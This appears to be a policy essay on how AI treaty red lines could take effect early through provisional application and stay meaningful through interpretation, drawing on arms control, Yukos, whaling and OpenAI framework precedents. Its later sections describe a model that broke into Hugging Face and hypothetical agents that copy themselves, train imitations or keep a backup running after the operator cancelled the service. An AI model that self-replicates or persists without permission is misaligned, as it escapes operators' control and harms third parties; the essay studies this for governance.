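The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Some states were slow to ratify it, and the break-up of the Soviet Union increased the number of parties to 29. At a meeting on 10 July 1992, all 29 signed the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), agreeing to apply the whole treaty for up to 120 days from 17 July. They had already been applying parts of the treaty provisionally, including the article under which they held the meeting.

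The last two states, Belarus and Kazakhstan, ratified on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November. Provisional application had brought it into use 115 days earlier, and inspections took place in that time. Britain carried out 21 inspections in former Warsaw Pact countries and received seven during the 120-day period of intensive inspections, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the record of the UK parliament.

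The parties also agreed to count every deadline linked to entry into force from 17 July. The three-year period for reducing weapons therefore began 120 days later, on 14 November 1992. If they had counted from 9 November, it would have begun in March 1993.

Syria used provisional application in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. On 14 September it deposited its formal acceptance of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would enter into force for Syria 30 days later, but Syria asked to apply it immediately. The convention has no rule on provisional application. The Director-General forwarded the request to the parties (OPCW, 2013), and none objected.

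Syria disclosed its chemical weapons programme on 19 September. According to a United Nations timeline (2013), the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on the programme on 27 September, and the UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously. An advance team reached Damascus on 1 October, 13 days before the convention entered into force for Syria.

Provisional application probably explains only part of this outcome. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate the weapons the same day Syria made its request, and the Security Council then backed the plan. The legal basis was also weaker than in 1992. The parties' silence would not meet the Commission's later standard of express acceptance, so Syria might have disputed its early obligations if it had stopped cooperating before 14 October.

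The third case shows that states can leave provisional application unused for a long time. The London Protocol, which restricts dumping at sea, bans the export of waste for dumping, and this prevented countries from sending captured carbon dioxide abroad for storage under the seabed. On 30 October 2009, the parties adopted an amendment to allow these exports, in IMO's *Resolution LP.3(4)* (2009), but too few ratified it for it to take effect.

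A year later, Garrett (2010) compared five ways around the problem in a presentation for the International Energy Agency. She considered an agreed interpretation "desirable but unlikely" and judged provisional application the best option. The parties did not act on it until October 2019. IEAGHG's *Positive Developments on the London Convention's Export Amendment* (2019) describes the proposal by the Netherlands and Norway. The proposal relied on Article 25 and invited willing states to file declarations that they would apply the amendment provisionally, and it urged the others to accept the amendment. The parties then adopted a resolution that allows such exports under certain conditions, according to IMO's *Addressing barriers to transboundary carbon capture and storage*.

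Almost ten years had passed since the 2009 amendment, although Article 25 had been available throughout. The parties could have avoided most of the delay by including provisional application in the amendment itself.

The London amendment also differs from a red line because it relaxed a ban, so a country that applied it early gained permission to do something it wanted to do. A state that applies a stricter AI rule early accepts limits that its rivals have not. The 1992 agreement is the better model for this problem because all 29 states took on the burden on the same day.

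### Parliaments and easy exits

Where parliament must approve a treaty first, the constitution may rule out provisional application. Critics can also object that early application puts pressure on legislators. If a government has already closed a research programme under a provisional rule, parliament is voting on whether to reopen it. The International Law Commission insists that provisional application is not a way around domestic procedures, but its guide cannot prevent governments from using it to bypass them.

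States have dealt with this by making early application depend on national law. Free trade agreements between the European Free Trade Association and other countries, for example, let a state apply them provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit". Governments can also consult legislators first. In 1992 the US president and leading senators had to approve the plan for the conventional forces treaty before American negotiators could propose it to their allies. A time limit also helps, because a parliament may accept 120 days of early application more readily than an indefinite period.

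Easy exit is a more serious problem for a red line. A government could apply the rule while its developers were behind and leave once they were close to a breakthrough. Drafters can require notice and keep some duties in force afterwards. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects investments in energy, did both. A signatory that gave notice to end provisional application remained bound for another 60 days, and investments made before then kept their protection for 20 more years. An AI treaty could similarly keep its rules in force for any model trained before the exit.

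### The Yukos award

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 but never ratified it. Under Article 45, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could opt out by making a declaration when it signed, but Russia did not.

Between 2003 and 2006, Russian authorities drove the oil company Yukos into bankruptcy with huge tax demands. Its majority shareholders used the treaty to take Russia to arbitration, and in July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them more than $50 billion. Russia argued that it had never validly agreed to arbitration, because its parliament had not approved the treaty. The outcome depended largely on the clause about national law, which judges and arbitrators read in different ways:

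| Decision | What the clause requires | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration tribunal, 2009 | National law must allow provisional application in principle | Must face arbitration |
| Hague District Court, 2016 | Each article of the treaty must fit national law | Award annulled |
| Hague Court of Appeal, 2020 | National law must not exclude certain kinds of treaty provision from provisional application | Award restored |

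The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) thought the appeal court's reading was probably right but did not have to settle the point, because it held that Russia would lose even if each article had to be tested separately. A treaty is "not inconsistent" with national law if the two do not conflict, even if national law has no matching rule.

Russia lost its last challenge in the Netherlands, over alleged fraud in the arbitration, on 17 October 2025, almost 31 years after signing the treaty. By then the debt, with interest, had passed $65 billion, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The shareholders had collected very little of it. OSW mentions the sale of Russian trademarks for €1.6 million and the seizure of a plot of land in London. The High Court of England and Wales' *Hulley v Russia* (2026) shows that the two sides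 were still fighting over enforcement in January 2026.

Leaving the treaty did not remove the risk of claims either. Russia announced in August 2009 that it would not ratify, but it had not opted out of the 20-year protection for existing investments. Voon and Mitchell calculate in *Ending International Investment Agreements* that Russia could face further claims until October 2029.

The award strongly supports careful drafting, but it is a weaker argument against provisional application in general. Russia became liable because the treaty gave private investors the right to bring claims, which arms control treaties normally do not. Drafters of a red line could leave out that right, although a foreign company might still sue under a separate investment treaty if a government stopped the company's work.

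Asking states to opt in is also safer. Russia took on obligations by signing without making a declaration, whereas under the London Protocol's 2019 arrangement a state takes on obligations only after filing one. Opting in leaves a government less room to claim later that it did not know what it had accepted, but fewer states may take part.

### A red line adopted today

Suppose a treaty already in force bans the release of AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. On 5 December 2026 the parties adopt an amendment that also bans building such systems or using them inside a company. The amendment will enter into force when two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, which takes more than a year. Until then, any state can file a declaration to apply the amendment provisionally from 1 January 2027, and can stop with 60 days' notice.

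| State's position in 2027 | Building or internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the amendment provisionally | Must prevent it | Must prevent it |
| Has signed the amendment but awaits its parliament's approval | May allow it, within limits | Must prevent it |
| Has not signed the amendment | May allow it | Must prevent it |

From 1 January, a state that applies the amendment provisionally must stop its developers from doing the prohibited work. If a laboratory continues in March because no national law forbids the work, the state breaches its obligation to the other states applying the amendment. It cannot demand that parties not applying the amendment stop similar work. If it gives notice on 1 June that it is ending provisional application, its obligation ends on 31 July and the laboratory may resume in August, but the state remains responsible for the March breach.

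A state that has signed but not ratified may let its companies continue, but under the Vienna Convention it must not defeat the amendment's purpose before it has decided whether to join. Ordinary testing would probably be lawful, but helping a company move copies of a self-improving system abroad, where the future ban could not reach them, might not be. Lawyers could argue over many cases in between.

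A state that has not signed is bound only by the old ban on release. It could invite developers from stricter countries to move their work there. The stricter countries could respond under their own laws, for instance by restricting exports of AI chips.

A government that had stopped its developers in January might feel strong pressure to give notice by the summer as AI advanced elsewhere. The amendment could reduce that pressure by delaying provisional application until both the United States and China had filed declarations. Neither country would then have to stop alone, but either could keep provisional application from starting by not filing.

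The parties could also combine the two tools. If the treaty provided for tacit acceptance after one year, the amendment would bind every state that had not objected by 5 December 2027, unless more than a third of the parties had objected. Some governments would probably object as a precaution while they waited for their parliaments, and could withdraw the objection later. States that had stopped early would at least know how long they might have to wait for the others.

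## Whether interpretation can keep AI red lines meaningful

A treaty that takes effect early can still be unclear. In the example of self-improving systems, a government could file its declaration on time and then argue that its laboratory's model does not improve itself "significantly". The parties would have to agree on what "significantly" means, and international law limits how far they can stretch its meaning without amending the treaty.

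### How far the law lets interpretation go

Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to consider any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. They must also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, if this establishes that the parties agree on its meaning. Interpreters weigh this evidence together with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose.

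The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains 13 conclusions on how to use such evidence, which the International Law Commission completed in 2018. A conference decision counts as an agreement on interpretation only to the extent that the parties agree in substance, whatever procedure they used, so even a decision adopted by consensus may not count. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on autonomous weapons without accepting the definition as a legal one.

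An agreed interpretation need not be legally binding, but the parties must know about it and accept it. It carries more weight if it is clear and specific. A deal to suspend a rule temporarily does not count as an interpretation. Independent experts working under a treaty can prompt the parties to agree on an interpretation, but no one may presume from a state's silence that it has accepted the experts' reading.

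The line between interpretation and amendment is less exact. The parties may narrow or widen the range of possible meanings, and the Commission presumes that they intend to interpret the treaty rather than amend it. But states have not generally recognised that practice alone can amend a treaty. The parties to a red line could probably agree that "explicit human authorisation" includes an engineer approving a model's work in batches, but they could hardly agree that it includes work no human approved, because the word "human" would then have no effect.

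Drafters can give interpreters more latitude by stating in the treaty that they expect certain terms to evolve with technology. Otherwise, interpreters have to work out from other evidence, including later practice, whether the original parties intended those terms to evolve.

### The whaling case

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", but does not define the phrase. In 1987, just after a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect for Japan, the country began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Under a second programme, it planned to take 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and up to 935 minke whales a season.

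Australia took Japan to court in May 2010, arguing that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission had narrowed the exception so that researchers could kill whales only if no other method was available. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in March 2014. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish an agreement among them. The resolutions that had passed by consensus only asked governments to consider whether other methods would work. Japan had to give these recommendations due regard, but they had not changed the rule.

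*Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* gives such resolutions a somewhat larger role. Greenwood noted that a simple majority can adopt a recommendation, but he thought that resolutions of a body representing every member state form part of the parties' practice and can help with interpretation.

Japan lost the case, although the judges never defined "scientific research". They held that a government could not decide for itself whether its whaling was for science. They examined whether the programme's design, including the number of whales, was reasonable for its stated aims, and found that it was not. Japan ended the programme, started a smaller one in 2015 and left the convention in 2019.

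The judgment raises a doubt about the OPCW's 2021 decision on "law enforcement", which ten states voted against. Those states could argue that a vote they lost did not establish an agreement between the parties. Supporters could answer that a conference decision's legal effect depends primarily on the treaty and its rules of procedure, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows decisions by a two-thirds vote. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by stating that an interpretation adopted by vote binds every party. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement lets three-quarters of the members adopt an interpretation, but forbids them to use this power to undermine the amendment rules.

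### A fixed ban with changing guidance

The whaling case also supports the view that interpretation can keep a red line meaningful. Because the 1946 phrase described why people kill whales rather than which equipment they use, judges could apply it to a research programme that the drafters could not have foreseen. The general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise covered novichoks before anyone listed them.

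Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, also argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that even wise standards can deteriorate over time if they rest on fixed technical figures. He said his department was therefore trying to define irresponsible behaviour in cyberspace by its effects instead of by the tools attackers use.

An AI treaty could combine a lasting ban with guidance that a council revises by vote. The ban might forbid AI systems to copy themselves onto a computer without permission from whoever controls it. The guidance could describe known methods of copying, set standard tests and give examples of valid permission. The ban would cover a new method even if the guidance did not mention it, so the method would stay illegal even if the council took months to revise the guidance.

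Parties could also apply such a ban quickly if they had good evidence. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that one way a model can reach it is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model met this description. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. Classifying the model took 25 days, although OpenAI was judging its own product and had all the evidence.

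When a ban is worded in terms of effects, a breach may become clear only after the harm is done. This matters less for whaling, where a court can stop next season's hunt, than for an AI system that has already spread to computers its developer does not control.

### When interpretation comes too late

If a council takes a year to decide whether a model crosses a red line, the developer will often have replaced that model by then. The decision may still help with later models if it explains a term. If it is based on one model's test results, it will probably help little, because the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year at the current rate.

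The council may also lack the facts, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold models far stronger than their public ones. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders should learn more from this, but it is a voluntary pilot.

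Even a developer can misjudge its own model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a treaty body had asked OpenAI beforehand whether the model was dangerous, it might have received an honest but wrong answer.

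The whaling judgment also gives leading states an advantage. The United States or China could block an interpretation of an AI treaty if the treaty required consensus. If the treaty allowed voting, either state could vote against the interpretation and then deny that the parties had agreed to it, unless the treaty made voted interpretations binding. The state with the most advanced developers would usually have the strongest reason to do this.

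Delay can also change what a treaty means. A company's conduct does not count as the parties' practice, but a government's reaction to that conduct may. Under the 2018 conclusions, a state's silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a response. If several governments let their companies run agents that start copies of themselves, and no other party objects for two years, those governments could argue that everyone had accepted the practice. Iran had a similar argument after the IAEA accepted late reactor designs for 22 years. States can protect themselves by objecting promptly, but only if they know about the practice.

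### Loosening the missile rules for drones

Interpretation can also weaken a rule. Through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), 35 countries limit exports of missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, under political commitments rather than a treaty. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting Category I systems, which can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Some large military drones, including the Reaper and the Global Hawk, also meet this threshold, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

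In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour under the lighter rules for Category II. American officials adjusted the proposal repeatedly and raised it at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, but did not get consensus. On 24 July 2020, after 28 months, the White House announced that it would use its "national discretion" to apply the change to American exports.

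Ford defended this as a correct reading of the rules. He argued that a presumption is not a prohibition and that the MTCR's guidelines leave each export decision to the exporting government. The text supports him on both points, and American officials would still review each sale. He also argued that countries outside the group, including China, were selling drones with fewer safeguards, so the old rule restrained responsible sellers without stopping the spread of drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) summarises the view of opponents, who stressed the need to keep standards widely regarded as effective.

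The United States loosened its reading of the MTCR again on 15 September 2025. Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported that it would now treat advanced military drones like fighter jets such as the F-16 instead of like missile systems. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, described this second change as unilateral too. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* described the change as modest and called for more radical reform. The first reinterpretation had not ended efforts to loosen the rule, and each later proposal started from a looser version of it.

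One state's reading of a treaty would not by itself establish an agreement between the parties. But a powerful state faces few consequences for acting on its own reading if no court has jurisdiction and other governments cannot penalize it. Congress restrained the Reagan administration's broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty. An AI treaty would need a similar check, preferably one that does not depend on the domestic politics of the state whose reading is in dispute.

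### OpenAI's changes to its own thresholds

AI companies can redefine their limits much faster than treaty bodies can, because they write the limits themselves. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower.

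In April 2025 OpenAI replaced those limits with conditions. It would now release models with "High" capability, and develop models with "Critical" capability, if safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

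The change was smaller than the labels suggest. The earlier scores already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could pass under either version. However, the first version set a level of remaining risk at which development had to stop, while the second relied on a judgement about whether safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

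Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out, and 11 days later it promised to revise the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

Some of the immediate changes were stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, while the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever its more capable models underwent reinforcement learning or evaluations with tools. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

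On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any such training of a frontier model continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release.

OpenAI tightened its practices within weeks of a serious incident, which no treaty body in the earlier cases could have done. But it had also loosened its rules in 2025, when competition gave it a reason to, and outsiders could not veto either change. A treaty could require companies to act at once on new evidence, but allow only a body they do not control to relax the rules.

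### A ban on self-copying over two years

Suppose a treaty enters into force on 1 January 2027 that forbids its parties to let anyone develop or use an AI system "able to copy itself to other computers and persist there without permission". In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) mentions self-replication as one possible basis for a limit, but warns that nobody yet knows how to specify capability levels that developers could not game.

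In the spring of 2027, a programming agent rents a second server and starts another copy of its software to finish a job sooner. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the developer's machines. The developer's government argues that the AI system has not copied itself, because only an ordinary program has moved.

By early 2028, another agent has trained a smaller model to imitate it and left that model on a customer's computer. Later that year, a third agent sets up backups that restart whenever a server fails, because its operator told it to keep a service running. When the operator cancels the service, one backup keeps running for nine days. The operator had given permission for backups in general, but not for one to keep running after the service was cancelled.

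A test from January 2027 would be a poor guide to these later systems. The table assumes that a state raises all the disputed terms on 1 March 2027, and that settling them takes as long as states needed to settle a comparable question.

| Disputed term | What the parties must decide | Who could settle it | Closest precedent | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Persist" | How many hours a copy may run | Conference, by voting on a number in an annex | Ozone adjustments, about 14 months | May 2028 |
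| "Copy itself" | Which methods count, such as training an imitation | Council, on expert advice | Novichoks, 407 days to decide and 600 to take effect | April 2028, binding in October |
| "AI system" | Whether it means the weights or also the software around them | All parties, after consulting engineers | Repair of the intrusion software control, 21 months | December 2028 |
| "Able to" | How often a system must succeed, and with which safeguards removed | Technical body with access to the models | Radar tests "in an ABM mode", almost four years | Around the end of 2030 |
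| "Without permission" | Whose permission is needed, and how specific it must be | Conference or a court | "Law enforcement", seven years | 2034 |

Three of the five terms could be settled within two years, but the parties would probably still be arguing about "able to" and "without permission". Whether a developer has broken the rule depends largely on those two terms. A court might not be much faster. The whaling case took 46 months from Australia's application to the judgment.

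These dates are rough, and other comparisons would give different ones. The ABM commission agreed on what counted as dismantling a launcher in 13 months, while states needed 12 years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons. An incident as alarming as the Salisbury attack could speed up any of the five answers.

The drafters could save more time by defining permission before they sign than through any later procedure. The Hugging Face incident is a test case. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

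If a treaty required only the developer's permission, OpenAI's government could argue that the company had authorised a hacking test. If it required the permission of whoever controls each computer, there would be little to dispute, because Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. Some hard cases would remain, such as a cloud provider that automatically rents servers to any customer with a valid payment card, including an AI agent, without knowing what the customer will run on them.

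Drafters could also drop "able to" and ban only the act of copying. The parties would then not need to agree on a test of ability, and server logs might provide evidence of a breach. But the ban would apply only once a system had copied itself, and by then the developer might be unable to find every copy. It may be better to ban the act permanently and put the test of ability in an annex, as a condition for releasing a model. A dispute about the test would then leave the ban intact.

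### What applies while nobody decides

Some disputes will outlast several generations of models, so the rule that applies until a dispute is settled may matter more than the final interpretation. That rule also determines which states gain from delay.

| Rule until the parties decide | Effect of no decision | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted until clarified | Disputed work continues | The developer and its government |
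| Prohibited until clarified | Disputed work stops | Rivals of the developer |
| Limit lapses unless renewed | The limit ends | States that want fewer limits |
| Limit tightens unless eased | The limit becomes stricter | States that want stronger limits |
| Limit relaxes once stated conditions are met | The limit stays | States that are content with the limit |

Prohibiting disputed work until the parties clarify the rule gives the developer's government a reason to attend meetings and propose wording. For the self-copying ban, developers would have to treat an imitation as a copy until the council decided otherwise. This could stop harmless work, since ordinary software routinely makes backups and starts extra copies of programs. Broad definitions can easily catch useful tools, as happened with the control on intrusion software. To reduce this risk, the council could publish a list of exempt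 practices on the day the treaty enters into force.

Who may grant exceptions is just as important. The MTCR's strong presumption against exports also prohibits by default, but each exporting government decides when to set it aside. In 2020 the United States set it aside for a class of its own products. An AI treaty should leave exceptions to the council so that the developer's government cannot grant them alone.

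Expiry dates work best when they apply to permissions instead of prohibitions. A laboratory's proof that its model cannot copy itself could expire after six months, or whenever the laboratory substantially changes the model. The laboratory would then have to repeat the test with current methods, and the old clearance would lapse even if the council was slow to act.

A numerical limit could tighten automatically. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a limit on training compute would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep up with better training methods. A treaty could schedule those cuts and let a majority of the parties suspend them if progress slowed. Governments would probably be more reluctant to join a treaty whose limits tighten without their consent.

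Finke asks instead when states should relax a limit, and considers a cap on training compute with the NATO countries and China as parties. Earlier treaties offer little guidance, because Finke surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a limit on AI by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. None does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A year without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Scientific progress on safety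 would track the danger more accurately, but experts disagree about how much is enough.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outside country catching up. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

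The plan gives the parties a deadline, which the working group on biological weapons has lacked in practice. But because an extension requires agreement, a state that wants the limit to end can simply reject every proposed condition for five years. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of parties could be enough to move to the next phase. The treaty could also keep the limit in force until the parties adopt conditions, but a state that expected the limit to last forever might then refuse to join.

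*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme for AI developers, in which companies would have to show at each new level of ability that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the level of ability at which this check would apply or how a company would pass it, so the proposal still lacks the definitions that cause most of the difficulty in treaties.

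### Whether to have a treaty at all

Some sceptics doubt that faster interpretation would save any AI treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support arms control but take several objections seriously. One is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and companies may give less weight to national interests. Another is that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating, whereas nuclear weapons changed over decades. Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come yet.

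Verification is perhaps the hardest problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. An agreed definition will not reassure a state much if it cannot check whether its rivals are complying.

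Ford's argument about drones raises another objection, that a treaty binding only careful states may move the work to less careful ones. This is a serious risk for AI if a capable country stays out, so Finke would let parties withdraw when an outsider catches up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Treaty advocates answer that going without one is also risky. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the industry's leaders make international legal efforts urgent. Without a treaty, limits on the strongest models depend largely on national laws and on rules that AI companies set and can rewrite themselves. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control reduced nuclear dangers between bitter rivals, and they want AI researchers to work with diplomats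 on better verification instead of waiting for governments to solve the problem.

The sceptics' case is stronger against a ban on capabilities than against a ban on conduct. Without better verification, states could dispute indefinitely whether a model can copy itself, but investigators can sometimes prove that an unauthorised copy is on another company's server.

States could also start with steps that need less agreement on definitions. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, through which rivals reduce risk by sharing information without accepting limits. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could be one such measure. If the two governments used it to report real cases of models copying themselves or escaping from tests, negotiators could check a proposed definition against those cases before anyone had to sign it.
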